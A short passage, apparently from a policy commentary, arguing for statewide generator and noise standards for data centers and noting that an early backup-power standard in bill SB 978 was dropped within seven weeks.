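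Statewide standards for generators and noise would protect people wherever a data center is built, which a city's ban can't do. The first version of SB 978 would have set such a standard for backup power at the largest data centers, but lawmakers removed it within seven weeks.
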